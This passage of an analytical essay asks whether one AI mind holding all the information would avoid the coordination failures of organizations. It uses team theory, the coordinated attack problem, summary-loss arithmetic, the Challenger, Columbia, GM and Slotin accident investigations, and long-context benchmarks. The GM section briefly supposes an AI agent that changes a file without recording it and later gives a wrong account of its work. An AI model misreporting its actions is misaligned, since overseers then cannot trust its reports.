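Team theory can measure the value of communication, but Marschak and Radner's model doesn't explain why communication is costly. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled a firm's managers as information processors of limited capacity. He measured the firm's efficiency by the number of processors it needed and the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

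Adding up a list of numbers shows where the delay comes from. If each manager can add two numbers in a minute, four managers can reduce eight numbers to four, two can reduce those to two, and one can then produce the total. That takes three minutes, and more managers wouldn't shorten it, because each round needs the results of the one before. Van Zandt and Radner (1996) point out in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* that the time to combine n items grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of n, however many managers are available. In this example, five hundred numbers take nine rounds and a million take only twenty.

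The hierarchy that minimizes delay in Radner's model differs from the usual company chart. The top manager reads some of the raw data instead of sitting idle while waiting for reports, and some low-level staff report directly to the top. A lead agent could likewise read some of the original files while its subagents work, which would waste less time and give it some unsummarized information.

Van Zandt and Radner then considered a manager who must keep making decisions while new data keep arriving. Reading a subordinate's report takes time the manager could spend on current data. They give an example in which the report is always worth less than a fresh observation, so one manager should make each decision alone even though assistants cost nothing. They compare this to preferring today's newspaper over a subordinate's summary of the last five days' news when events are moving fast.

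The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that firms can't expand their capacity to coordinate by hiring, because somebody has to compare each decision with all the others, and it "must therefore pass through a single brain". In Van Zandt and Radner's model, the difficulty is delay rather than an overloaded brain at the top. Combining information takes longer as the problem grows, so combined information is always older than raw information. But they found that larger organizations can have higher or lower costs per unit, depending on the statistical assumptions, so delay doesn't always limit size.

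Much of this favors a fast AI. Van Zandt and Radner observe that people are limited less by the size of a task than by how much they can do in a given time, and that one person with enough time could do almost any calculation that a group can. A mind a thousand times faster than a person effectively has a thousand times as long before each deadline.

Thinking faster doesn't make signals travel faster. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes at least a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world, and the reply takes another tenth. A person would hardly notice the delay, but it would seem like more than three minutes to a mind thinking a thousand times faster, and more than two days to one thinking a million times faster. The parts of such a mind would have to act on old reports from distant parts or stop and wait for new ones.

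A designer could avoid most signal delay by housing the whole mind in one building, but its sensors and machinery would still have to be where the work was. Like a Mars rover that can't wait for instructions from Earth, the equipment at a faulty power line may have to disconnect the line before a controller on another continent could know about the fault. Some decisions therefore have to be made locally, but signal delay matters only for dangers that develop very quickly. It can't explain why a warning sits in a file for a year.

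### Agreement over an unreliable channel

The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990) give the single-mind idea an exact form in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. In the earlier example of the solvent and the seal, the company's two divisions had distributed knowledge of the danger, though neither knew about it. A fact is common knowledge, the other extreme, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

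Halpern and Moses show that when processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. This is probably the best formal support for the claim that a single mind would escape coordination failures. But they count a processor as knowing everything that follows from its information, including conclusions it has never worked out. By that definition, an agent with access to a huge archive knows about every danger recorded there, even those in files it has never opened.

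Two members with the same goal may be unable to be sure they have agreed if they have separate memories and can only exchange messages. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

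The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He doesn't know whether it arrived, so he won't attack until he hears back. The second general sends an acknowledgement, but she knows he won't attack unless he receives it, so she needs to know that it arrived. He would have to acknowledge her acknowledgement, and so on.

More messages can't help. If some plan guaranteed a joint attack, the sender of its last message would have to attack whether or not the message arrived, because he can't tell. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the receiver would also have to attack either way, so the generals could drop that message. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and eventually all of them. But with no messages the second general doesn't know about the plan, so no such plan can exist. The generals therefore never attack, even on a night when every message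 gets through.

Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels of "she knows that he knows". Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages is enough. They also considered a channel that never loses a message but may deliver it either at once or after a short delay. Each extra level then takes one more delay, so the two sides still never reach common knowledge.

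The theorem has limited practical importance. The generals could accept a tiny risk instead of demanding certainty. If each messenger independently has a nine in ten chance of getting through, and the first general sends five and then attacks regardless, he will attack alone about once in 100,000 attempts. When messages are sure to arrive, a shared clock or an exactly known delivery time also removes the difficulty. Most joint work doesn't require everyone to act at the same instant. If parties only have to act within a few seconds of one another, a weaker form of agreement is enough, and computer networks routinely reach it.

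Copies of one model also have the advantage of shared training. Halpern and Moses note that members of a system can start with common knowledge if somebody builds it into them before they join, and training does something like this. If the generals had agreed years ago to attack at dawn on the first of May, they would need no messenger. But training can't include anything discovered afterward, such as a new danger. Over a channel that may fail, copies can become very confident that they all know about the danger, but never completely certain.

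### What a summary can carry

Most messages between agents are summaries, and a result from information theory called the data processing inequality limits what a summary can do. Let Y be the answer to some question, such as whether a tank is about to leak. Let C be the full context, and M a summary that somebody writes from C. Then

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

I(Y;C), the mutual information between Y and C, is the average amount by which learning C reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The inequality means that a reader can't learn more about the answer from a summary than from the original.

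Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this to compare one AI agent with several that pass messages. Their argument applies to decisions as well as to information. Someone with the full context could write the same summary and do whatever its reader would have done, so the best decision from the full context is at least as good as the best decision from the summary.

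A summary can lose all the relevant information even when it is accurate and fairly complete. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If all four combinations of positions are equally likely, a record of both positions provides one bit of information about the light, enough to determine whether it is on. A summary that gives only the bottom switch's position is accurate and keeps half the record, but it provides zero bits about the light.

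Two conditions limit how far the inequality counts against dividing work. First, the writer of the summary must have no source besides C. A subagent that inspects the tank can report something that was never in the lead agent's files. Second, the single reader must make full use of the context. Tran and Kiela point out that a reader who uses a long context badly is really working from a degraded version of it, and the inequality doesn't show whether that version is more informative than a good summary. An exhausted inspector who skims a thousand pages may learn less than a colleague who reads one carefully written page. We need experiments to find out how badly current models use long contexts.

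Summaries also tend to lose more detail about rare problems than about common ones. Garicano and Prat describe a model, from earlier work with Jacques Crémer, of a salesman who reports customers' problems to an engineer in a limited vocabulary. The vaguer the salesman's word, the longer the engineer takes to find the problem. The best vocabulary has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones. In one case with two words, the vaguer word covers 61% of the range of possible problems but only 37% of the problems that actually come in. A sensible organization would choose this vocabulary because it saves time overall, but a strange new fault will then probably reach the engineer under a heading like "other".

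### A worked example of layered summaries

The figures in this example are illustrative. A project has 500 million tokens of records, where a token is a short piece of text, on average a bit less than a word. The AI's context window holds 1 million tokens, so no single instance can read everything at once. The AI divides the records among 500 instances, and each reads 1 million tokens and writes a 10,000-token summary. The summaries total 5 million tokens, which is still too much for one instance, so five more instances each read 100 summaries and condense them into 10,000 tokens. A final instance makes the decision from the resulting 50,000 tokens, one for every 10,000 in the records.

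Suppose each summary preserves an important fact with probability 0.95. The fact must survive two summaries to reach the final reader, so it arrives with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Suppose also that a danger becomes visible only when someone puts two facts together, and the facts pass through different middle readers. If the facts are kept or lost independently, both arrive with probability 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.81. The final reader therefore misses nearly one such danger in five, even though every instance is loyal and good at its job.

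Facts that have to be combined often look unimportant separately, so a summary only 1% as long as the text it covers may leave them out. If a fact has a 50% chance of surviving each of two rounds of summarizing, it has a 25% chance of reaching the top, and two such facts have a 6% chance of both reaching it. Even 50% may be too high for summaries this short.

| Chance that a fact survives one summary | Chance that it reaches the final reader | Chance that two facts from different branches both do |
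|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The chance of catching the danger depends on where the two facts meet. If a single first-level reader has both, it can recognize the danger immediately and report it as a danger. If the facts are with different first-level readers under the same middle reader, they meet with probability 0.25. If the middle reader then recognizes the danger, and its warning survives the last summary with probability 0.95, the warning reaches the final reader with probability 0.24, four times the earlier figure. Crémer similarly showed that a firm should group its units so that dealings between divisions are as predictable as possible. An AI could do the same by giving related records to the same reader, but that only helps with connections that somebody expected.

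The AI could compare the records directly instead of relying on summaries. Checking the 500 readers' material in pairs takes 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 comparisons. Each covers 2 million tokens, twice what fits in the window, so the AI would have to split each one further. Even without this extra splitting, it would read the whole archive about 499 times. Finding dangers that depend on three facts from three different readers would take more than 20 million comparisons.

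### What more intelligence would change

The final reader can, however, go back to the records. If something in the summaries looks odd, it can send the 500 readers out again with a specific question, which requires one more pass through the archive. The full pairwise comparison would take as much reading as 499 such questions. This weakens the example considerably, since the 50,000 tokens no longer have to contain every relevant fact. They only have to contain enough to prompt the right question, unless the final reader thinks of it unprompted.

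Context windows can also grow. With a window of 5 million tokens, 100 readers would be enough, and their summaries would fit in a single window with no middle layer. The chance that both facts that look unimportant would get through would rise from 0.06 to 0.25. With a window of 500 million tokens, no summaries would be needed. But the records may grow too, especially if thousands of AI agents are producing logs.

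Better judgement would help at every layer. If a more intelligent summarizer raised a fact's chance of surviving from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of both facts arriving would rise from 0.06 to 0.66, and at 0.99 it would be 0.96. Such a mind would know more about which details tend to matter, ask better questions and choose better ways to divide the work. Copies of it would also have an advantage over human staff because they all have the same general knowledge. Some hierarchies exist because it is expensive to teach everyone everything, so most workers learn to handle common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, as in a model of Garicano's.

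Intelligence can't make a signal outrun light or guarantee agreement over a channel that may fail. It also can't get more information about the answer from a summary than the summary contains, although a more capable reader will get closer to that limit. These limits probably cause few accidents, because most disasters develop over hours or years, a one-in-100,000 chance of failing to agree is usually tolerable, and a mind that suspects a summary is incomplete can open the original.

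Facts that look harmless until someone combines them are a harder case. Good general knowledge often helps. A reader who sees that a tank will hold a strong solvent can guess that the seals matter and ask what they are made of. But someone who sees only one of the two switches for a staircase light can't tell whether the light is on, however intelligent they are. Computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, two parties who each hold some items from a long list must exchange an amount of data proportional to the length of the list to find out reliably whether they have an item in common. Real dangers usually have more structure than that, and a mind that understood the structure could look in the right places. How much it would still miss depends on how often the important connection is one that even a very good engineer would have had no reason to check.

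## Accident investigations: what divided knowledge did and did not cause

Accident investigators spend months working out who in an organization knew what, and when, so their reports are a good source of connections that someone should have made. The reports also contain enough detail to apply the single-mind test of whether one mind that knew everything anyone involved knew would have prevented the accident.

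Pooling knowledge can't supply a fact that nobody has. If nobody has tested a part, the combined mind won't know whether it works either, and will find out only if it thinks a test is worthwhile.

### How NASA came to accept the damage

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. On 28 January 1986, hot gas blew past an O-ring in Challenger's right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. When Columbia came back into the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

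Vaughan attributes both accidents to the same three causes. The first is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because earlier instances did no harm. The second is a culture of production, in which schedules and budgets came to shape engineering decisions. The third is structural secrecy, which hid the seriousness of the damage from the people at the top.

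In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for people who fight forest fires, Vaughan describes how NASA normalized the O-ring damage. The engineers had expected no damage to the rings. When a booster first came back with a damaged ring, they analysed it, decided a second ring behind it would hold if the first one failed, and judged the joint an acceptable risk. Later assessments built on that one. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three nights of about 20°F (−7°C), and hot gas eroded the first ring and reached the second. The engineers suspected the cold but couldn't prove it, and they thought Florida unlikely to have such weather again, so nobody hurried to collect data on temperature. By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. This astonished outsiders after the accident, but it had reassured the engineers, because they expected their new way of seating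 the rings to cause more erosion.

Divided knowledge is hard to blame for this, because one small group made these judgements and knew about its earlier ones. A single mind would have had the same run of safe flights to learn from, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle's 25th. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 were all safe. A mind can know this and still treat each safe landing as evidence that the design is safe, as NASA's engineers seem to have done.

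A single mind would have had an advantage in studying all the flights together. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers examined each O-ring or foam incident separately, and NASA had no systematic way to track trends. An AI with every flight record could quickly have compared damage with temperature, but it would first have had to choose to make that comparison. The booster engineers realized in 1985 that they needed cold-weather data but put off the work because they had already classified the damage as acceptable.

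The foam problem followed a similar course. In October 2002 a large piece came off the tank and dented part of a booster. NASA reviewed the problem before the next flight, decided that it was safe to keep flying, and launched that flight. Columbia flew next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that calling Columbia's foam strike dangerous would have required engineers and managers to contradict a review that many of them had just taken part in. A single mind would have no colleagues to contradict, but it would have to contradict its own recent decision, which it had made for reasons that seemed good enough at the time.

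Vaughan found that the engineers had absorbed production pressure themselves and thought about the schedule without anyone reminding them. When the cold forecast for Challenger's launch came in, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, set themselves a deadline of half past midnight for a decision. Ground crews would start filling the fuel tank then, and draining it would be slow and expensive. Shared values would not remove that pressure, because an AI that wanted both a safe flight and a punctual one would still have to trade one against the other, as each of these engineers did.

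Structural secrecy is closer to the popular idea of silos. At each higher stage of NASA's flight reviews, presentations had to be shorter and everyone had to agree, so doubts dropped out. The safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for money and couldn't run their own tests. A single mind could do without these layers. But the first judgement, that the damage was acceptable, came from the people who knew the parts best. Removing the levels above them would have removed places where information got lost, but also places where someone might have disagreed.

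Vaughan's account of Challenger and the board's account of Columbia agree closely, but they aren't independent. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan describes writing a chapter of the board's report. The board had its own documents and interviews, so the agreement is still some evidence that both accounts are right, but weaker than agreement between two separate inquiries would be.

### The teleconference before Challenger

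Forecasters expected Challenger's launch to be the coldest yet. The evening before, 34 people discussed the problem by telephone from three places: Thiokol in Utah, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which had also done the most damage to the O-rings.

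The engineers had prepared in a hurry. They divided up the charts, and some wrote the recommendation without seeing the data others were compiling. The finished set included figures suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, and others showing damage on the warmest launch, at 75°F. A few charts came from earlier presentations in which engineers had used the same data to argue for launching.

Marshall's managers attacked the argument, and Thiokol's staff asked for time to talk privately. During that break, a senior vice president told the other managers to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

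Vaughan found that each site had misjudged the others. People in Alabama and Florida didn't know that the Utah engineers still objected. The Utah engineers didn't know that they had supporters elsewhere, or that during the private talk the other two sites expected the launch to be cancelled. Marshall's most senior decision-maker was already listing the people to call to stop the launch.

The decision to launch Challenger was clearly a coordination failure, and most of what failed to reach the decision-makers was opinion. A single mind would have had no colleagues whose silence it could mistake for agreement. It would also have had no customer to please, whereas Thiokol depended on NASA for business. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident, thought better communication would have been enough to prevent the launch. It concluded that if the decision-makers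 had known all the facts, "it is highly unlikely that they would have decided ..."

Several of Vaughan's findings make this less certain. The engineers who objected that night had for years recommended flying despite O-ring damage, and they continued to do so through 1985 as their worries grew. Some engineers favoured launching Challenger, and all but two of the engineers thought the case against launching was flawed and unlikely to convince the managers. The managers could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected between 40 and 50°F. Vaughan takes their decision not to wait as a sign that they believed the morning launch was safe.

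Nobody on the call knew whether the rings would seal at the forecast temperature. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who objected, said he had no data to quantify the danger. A single mind that pooled everyone's views would therefore have had a new concern, years of its own approvals, and charts with mixed evidence.

A single mind's decision would probably have depended on how it handled doubt. NASA normally required engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but that night its managers wanted proof that this one was unsafe. A single mind could make the same switch without noticing. If it had kept to the usual rule, it would have waited, and the seven astronauts would have survived that day. But the faulty joint would have stayed in use, at least until engineers finished the redesign they were already working on.

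### The photographs of Columbia's wing

NASA discovered Columbia's foam strike the day after launch, with two weeks of the flight still to go, and the news spread quickly. Engineers emailed film of it around the agency and estimated the foam's size and speed with remarkable accuracy. They couldn't judge the damage, though, because no launch camera had a clear view of the impact. The military might be able to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate attempts to arrange it:

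- On 17 January the head of the group that analysed launch film asked a manager at Kennedy.
- On 21 January a manager at United Space Alliance, NASA's main shuttle contractor, asked Lambert Austin, a senior manager in Houston, what it would take to get pictures.
- The same day, the engineers assessing the damage asked one of their leaders, Rodney Rocha, to make a request. He sent it through his own department instead of the managers in charge of the mission.

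By the next morning, Austin and another manager who had heard these requests had contacted the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then asked several colleagues whether anybody had a requirement for pictures, but she never asked the engineers who were assessing the damage. None of the colleagues knew of a requirement, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request, which Ham has said she didn't know about.

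Nobody in the chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do. Ham also reportedly thought that pictures would be pointless because NASA couldn't do anything about damage to the wing. A NASA study after the accident suggested that a rescue might have been possible. If a spacewalk had confirmed the hole on the fifth day of the flight, the crew could have made their supplies last until 15 February, and round-the-clock work could have made another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February. The board called this rescue challenging but feasible. It would have required a flawless countdown and exposed four more astronauts to the same foam problem.

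A single mind with the combined knowledge of the engineers, the military and the people preparing Atlantis would very likely have taken the pictures, since taking them would have required so little. The argument from divided knowledge therefore fits the last two weeks of Columbia's flight better than it fits anything that happened before the Challenger accident.

On the morning of the cancellation, Ham asked by email whether NASA could say that foam was too light to endanger a shuttle. Austin replied that afternoon with a capitalized "NO", explaining that every review since the start of the programme had found it impossible to rule out a catastrophe. So the person in charge had a written warning from an expert she had asked, and NASA still didn't get the pictures. The board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next mission, which she was due to help manage and which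 she worried the foam might delay. She had already told a colleague that the reasoning NASA used to keep flying after October's foam strike was "lousy". She had much of the relevant knowledge but was using it to answer a different question. An AI assigned to plan the next launch could likewise treat a warning about the current one as a scheduling problem.

Information was also lost on its way up to managers. The engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which Boeing had calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches. The foam was roughly 400 times bigger. Crater predicted holes deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers knew that it usually overestimated damage and judged that the tiles' dense inner layer would stop the foam. They presented the result as uncertain, but a manager left out the uncertainty when he condensed their presentation into a short spoken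 briefing for Ham's team. Specialists at another site could have checked how the engineers were interpreting Crater, but they weren't actively involved. A mind that read the full analysis and had the specialists' knowledge could have avoided both problems.

### The ignition switch

General Motors made the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. The key could slip from the running position to the "accessory" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine, cut power steering and power brakes, and stopped the airbags from working. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, after the defect had allegedly led to at least 13 deaths.

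GM's directors hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) traces the problem through a decade of committees. Most of this table comes from *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), his summary of the findings for a Senate subcommittee.

| When | What somebody knew | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
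| Before production | One engineer approved a switch that turned far more easily than GM's own specification allowed | GM's investigators didn't learn this until 2013 |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers knew that the key could slip and stall a moving car | They didn't realize that the airbags would then fail |
| 2006 | The same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number | Investigators couldn't see why newer cars had far fewer failures |
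| 2007 | GM staff noticed crashes in which Cobalt airbags didn't open | They didn't connect this with the switch, though people outside GM did |
| 2013 | An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and found the difference | Nothing essential, yet the recall took ten more months |

The second row matters most. GM's engineers thought of the stalls as an inconvenience, so the committees asked whether each possible fix was worth its cost. In February 2005 the company told its dealers about the problem and suggested that customers take unneeded items off their key rings. By March the engineers were ready to propose two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. One of the committees brought together engineers who worked on many different parts of the car to catch cases where a fault in one part affected another. Nobody noticed that the faulty switch affected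 the airbags, even though GM itself had designed the airbags to depend on the key's position.

The single-mind argument is strongest here, because a mind that knew how both the switch and the airbags worked could have seen the danger without special brilliance. Godown (2014), in *GM's Responses to Additional Questions*, told Congress that no single person at the company had been involved in all the events. Decision-making at GM was also divided, since Valukas could hardly identify anyone who had made the decisions.

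The part number is more ambiguous. Fortune (2014) reported that when a safety engineer asked in 2009 whether the switch had changed, the engineer responsible said it had not. He later testified that he didn't remember approving the change. Valukas believes the engineer kept the old number deliberately. If he was hiding something, an AI whose parts shared the same aims would have no reason to do the same. If he forgot, an AI could easily make the same mistake. An agent that changes a file without recording the change, and later loses the episode from its context, would sincerely give the same wrong answer.

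The GM case is also a less pure example of divided knowledge than it first appears. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, complained to Valukas that his report amounted to a legal defence of the company. It said he had left out material showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect in itself. If so, GM knew enough to act without understanding the airbags. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, federal prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect from its regulator. According to Courthouse News, GM's officials knew by the spring of 2012 that the defect had caused fatal accidents but waited another 20 months to tell the regulator.

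Divided knowledge can therefore explain much of the delay from 2005 until about 2011, but not what happened from 2012 on, when GM had most of the facts and was keeping them from outsiders. Better internal communication would not have protected drivers from this secrecy. If every part of the company had wanted only to protect it, GM might have kept the secret for longer.

### Louis Slotin's screwdriver

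Louis Slotin, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was not relying on anyone else's report when he received a lethal dose of radiation on 21 May 1946. He was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium core close to a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The 6.2-kilogram core sat between two half-shells of beryllium, a metal that reflects neutrons. The closer the shells came to closing, the more neutrons they reflected into the plutonium, and if they closed completely the reaction would sustain itself. Slotin was holding the gap open with a screwdriver, and the shells closed when it slipped.

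Slotin knew what would happen if the gap closed. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* reports that he had assembled the core of the first atomic bomb, which the United States tested in New Mexico in 1945. The Nuclear Museum's *The Death of Louis Slotin* reports that he had done the same experiment several times before. He was also teaching his skills that day to Alvin Graves, one of the seven people with him, who was about to take over his job, according to Canada's History's *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"*.

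There had also been a recent warning. Nine months earlier, another worker at the same laboratory had received a fatal dose while placing reflecting material around a plutonium core by hand. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists the same core mass and the same cause, "hand stacking reflector", for both accidents.

Pooling everything that the eight people in the room knew would have added little to what Slotin already knew. His judgement was at fault as well as his grip, though a machine would have a steadier grip. Screwdrivers often slip, and he had chosen to let everyone's safety depend on this one not slipping. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog Restricted Data (2016) that Slotin removed a shim, a small spacer, just before the slip. He had taken a safeguard away from a procedure that had always gone well, much as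 NASA's engineers came to trust their O-rings.

Slotin's death was only partly the failure of one mind. The laboratory had got used to doing such experiments by hand during the war because it was in a hurry, and it moved them to remote control only after he died. Any of his colleagues could have objected, and one with the authority to stop him might have saved his life. More minds would have helped here if at least one of them hadn't grown used to the danger.

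### Knowing how the story ends

Good evidence shows how all four accidents happened, so each reveals something that can go wrong. We can learn much less from them about how common each cause is, because accident boards don't investigate shuttle flights that land safely. The same divided NASA that accepted the foam also grounded its fleet, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and a cracked fuel duct. Organizations presumably catch many dangers despite their silos, and some because a second office takes a fresh look. Measuring the harm done by divided knowledge would require counting those successes too.

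Accident investigators already resemble the single mind in the argument. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board brought together what hundreds of people had known separately. It had a staff of more than 120 and the help of some 400 NASA engineers, examined more than 30,000 documents, and held more than 200 formal interviews. But it also knew that the foam had destroyed the shuttle, so it knew where to look.

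NASA's staff had no such guide. Each shuttle launch involved about 60 million components, and something went wrong on every mission. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the launches before Challenger to Russian roulette. The Columbia board replied that the comparison makes sense only in hindsight, because a Russian roulette player knows the next shot may kill, and NASA's staff didn't believe the next launch might.

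The single-mind test has the same bias, because Valukas has already picked out the two facts that the mind would need to connect, the slipping key and the dead airbags. His team collected more than 41 million documents. At an average of 300 words each, they would come to about 12 billion words, far more than any current AI model can take in at once. A fairer test would give an AI all of GM's records up to 2005, including every complaint about every other part, without mentioning airbags. The AI might still pass. "What else stops working when the key leaves the running position?" is an ordinary engineering question, and a system with time to ask such questions about every part would probably have found the answer. The O-rings would have been harder, because no document contained the answer.

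Accident reports also cannot establish how a different kind of mind would behave. Some of Thiokol's engineers kept quiet because their managers intimidated them, and the parts of an AI may have nobody to fear. But the engineers who first accepted the O-ring damage did so without being intimidated. They studied the evidence, found a reason to think the damage was harmless, and kept relying on that conclusion. To find out whether an AI would do the same, researchers have to give one all the facts and watch what it does.

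## Experiments on one model that holds all the information

If a model has a fact in its context window or its weights and still doesn't use it, departments and office politics can't be the cause. Researchers have tested both cases with documents, puzzles and coding tasks. None of these tests included a planted hazard, so the results are only indirect evidence about accidents.

### Finding and joining facts in a long text

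Researchers call the simplest long-context test a needle in a haystack. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes how they insert a sentence at a chosen depth in a long body of unrelated essays and ask the model for the fact in that sentence. By varying the depth and the length of the text, they can map where a model misses the sentence. In harder versions, they plant many facts, surround the target with near copies, or ask a question that the model can answer only by combining several facts.

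In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. When the answer was in the middle, GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points, and in the worst cases it was lower than with no documents at all.

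This weakness has largely gone for simple questions. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a short Google study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answers needle questions very accurately wherever the fact is, even when the text nearly fills the window. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) treats the plain needle test as largely saturated, meaning that recent models score too well for it to tell them apart. But models still lean heavily on matching words, and they get much worse when the relevant facts are numerous and scattered. The reliance on matching words could matter a good deal for safety, because the person who writes "the neoprene hose went soft" doesn't know that someone will later search for "rubber parts that fail in heat".

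GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI created, separates collecting facts from chaining them. The context contains a long list of links between nodes with meaningless names, rather like a railway map written out as thousands of separate connections. In the easier task the model must list every node that links directly to a given one. In the harder task it must list every node a certain number of links away, so it needs each answer to find the next. The score, called F1, falls when the model misses nodes or adds wrong ones, and 100 is perfect. Anthropic published these results in June 2026 with its Claude Mythos 5 model:

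| Model | Collecting, 256,000 tokens | Collecting, 1 million tokens | Chaining, 256,000 tokens | Chaining, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 scored about 2.5 points lower on the collecting task and nearly 12 points lower on the chaining task when the text was four times longer. The comparison between companies is rough because OpenAI produced the GPT-5.5 scores itself and Anthropic adjusted the scoring and the wording of the chaining questions. Both companies have since released newer models.

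An agent that can run programs could beat all of these scores by saving the list to a file and searching it with a few lines of code. That works because the list already states every connection, whereas GM's files had no line linking the ignition switch to the airbags.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, used more natural texts. They gathered 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they measured how much of the text the answer depended on, how widely that evidence was scattered, and how many steps, each depending on the one before, led from the evidence to the answer. The evidence typically made up less than 1% of the document. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

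Moving from a fairly easy question to a fairly hard one on any single measure lowered the predicted score by only one or two points, about as much as a similar increase in length did. Combinations of properties lowered scores more. Longer documents lowered scores sharply when the evidence was widely scattered but hardly at all when it was in one place, and questions that were moderately hard in all three respects were harder than questions that were extreme in one. These are correlations across one collection of questions, but they suggest that models struggle most to connect facts that are far apart and take a few steps of reasoning to join, the kind of connection that accident investigators find afterwards.

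Many safety questions also depend on everything in a file. An engineer who wants to know that no report contradicts a plan has to check every report, even after finding one that supports it. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested something similar with lists of random letter strings, each list about 128,000 tokens long. They asked models to find a run of five neighbouring strings that fitted certain patterns, and then asked for all such runs. Each list contained exactly one, so the right answer was the same both times. Most models were much less accurate on the second question, though Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Decoys that were correct except for one swapped pair also made the task harder. Jain and Velingker generally let the models write no more than 16,000 tokens, far too few to check a whole list in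 writing, so the models had to rely mostly on reading.

### Facts that sit in the weights

A model can consult a fact in its context from any direction, because the fact is there as text. A fact in the weights works differently, because training makes certain continuations of a text more likely and doesn't store the fact as a statement.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) is a clear early demonstration that a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. Berglund and colleagues trained models further on invented facts, such as that a particular person had composed a particular piece of music. When asked who had composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 also did worse in reverse on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could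 name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The effect appeared in models of every size tested. If the original statement was in the context, however, the models could reverse it.

The simplified claim that a model trained on "A is B" can't answer "B is A" needs a qualification. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this is a failure only when the reversed statement follows from the original. Every whale is a mammal, for example, but a model that refuses to say that every mammal is a whale is correct.

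Suppose a model's training data included a single technical report that a certain sealant breaks down in acetone. If someone asks about the sealant, the model may well mention acetone. But if someone planning a storeroom asks what to keep away from acetone, the model may leave the sealant out. This problem is probably less common for well-known facts than for rare hazards, because the training data states well-known facts many times and in both directions.

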